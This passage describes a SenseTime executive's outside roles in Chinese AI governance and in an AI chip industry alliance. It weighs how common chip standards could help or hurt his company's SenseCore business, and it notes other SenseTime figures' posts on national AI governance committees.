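In Shanghai, he advises a working group on governance in a zone where the authorities test AI technology and policy. SenseTime's ethics brochure presents this appointment as part of the committee's work with outside bodies, so it helped the company's reputation on ethics as well as Yang himself.

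He also has a role in the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence, a national academic society. The role gives him professional standing more than public authority. SenseTime leaves it out of his biography in the annual report.

### ICPA and influence on standards

ICPA is an industry group on AI chips and computing. As its chair, Yang can influence which problems the group works on and which companies it brings together, so he has more initiative there than on an expert panel. But he cannot impose rules on the industry or dictate how chipmakers design their products.

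The alliance's subject is closely related to Yang's job, since SenseCore has to make many incompatible Chinese chips work together. If chipmakers agreed on common ways for their products to run models and exchange data, SenseCore would have less adapting to do. Smaller chip companies could gain too, because customers could try their products more easily. But SenseCore also earns money by handling this complexity for customers, so full standardisation could remove part of its advantage. As chair, Yang would have to weigh the industry's interest in open standards against his own company's interests.

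Two other people at SenseTime hold more prominent outside posts on AI ethics and governance than Yang does. The chair of its ethics committee joined the industry ministry's technical committee on AI standards in December 2024 and, according to SenseTime, became joint leader of a national group on AI governance standards in June 2025. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor and independent director of SenseTime, has chaired China's national expert committee on AI governance since 2019.
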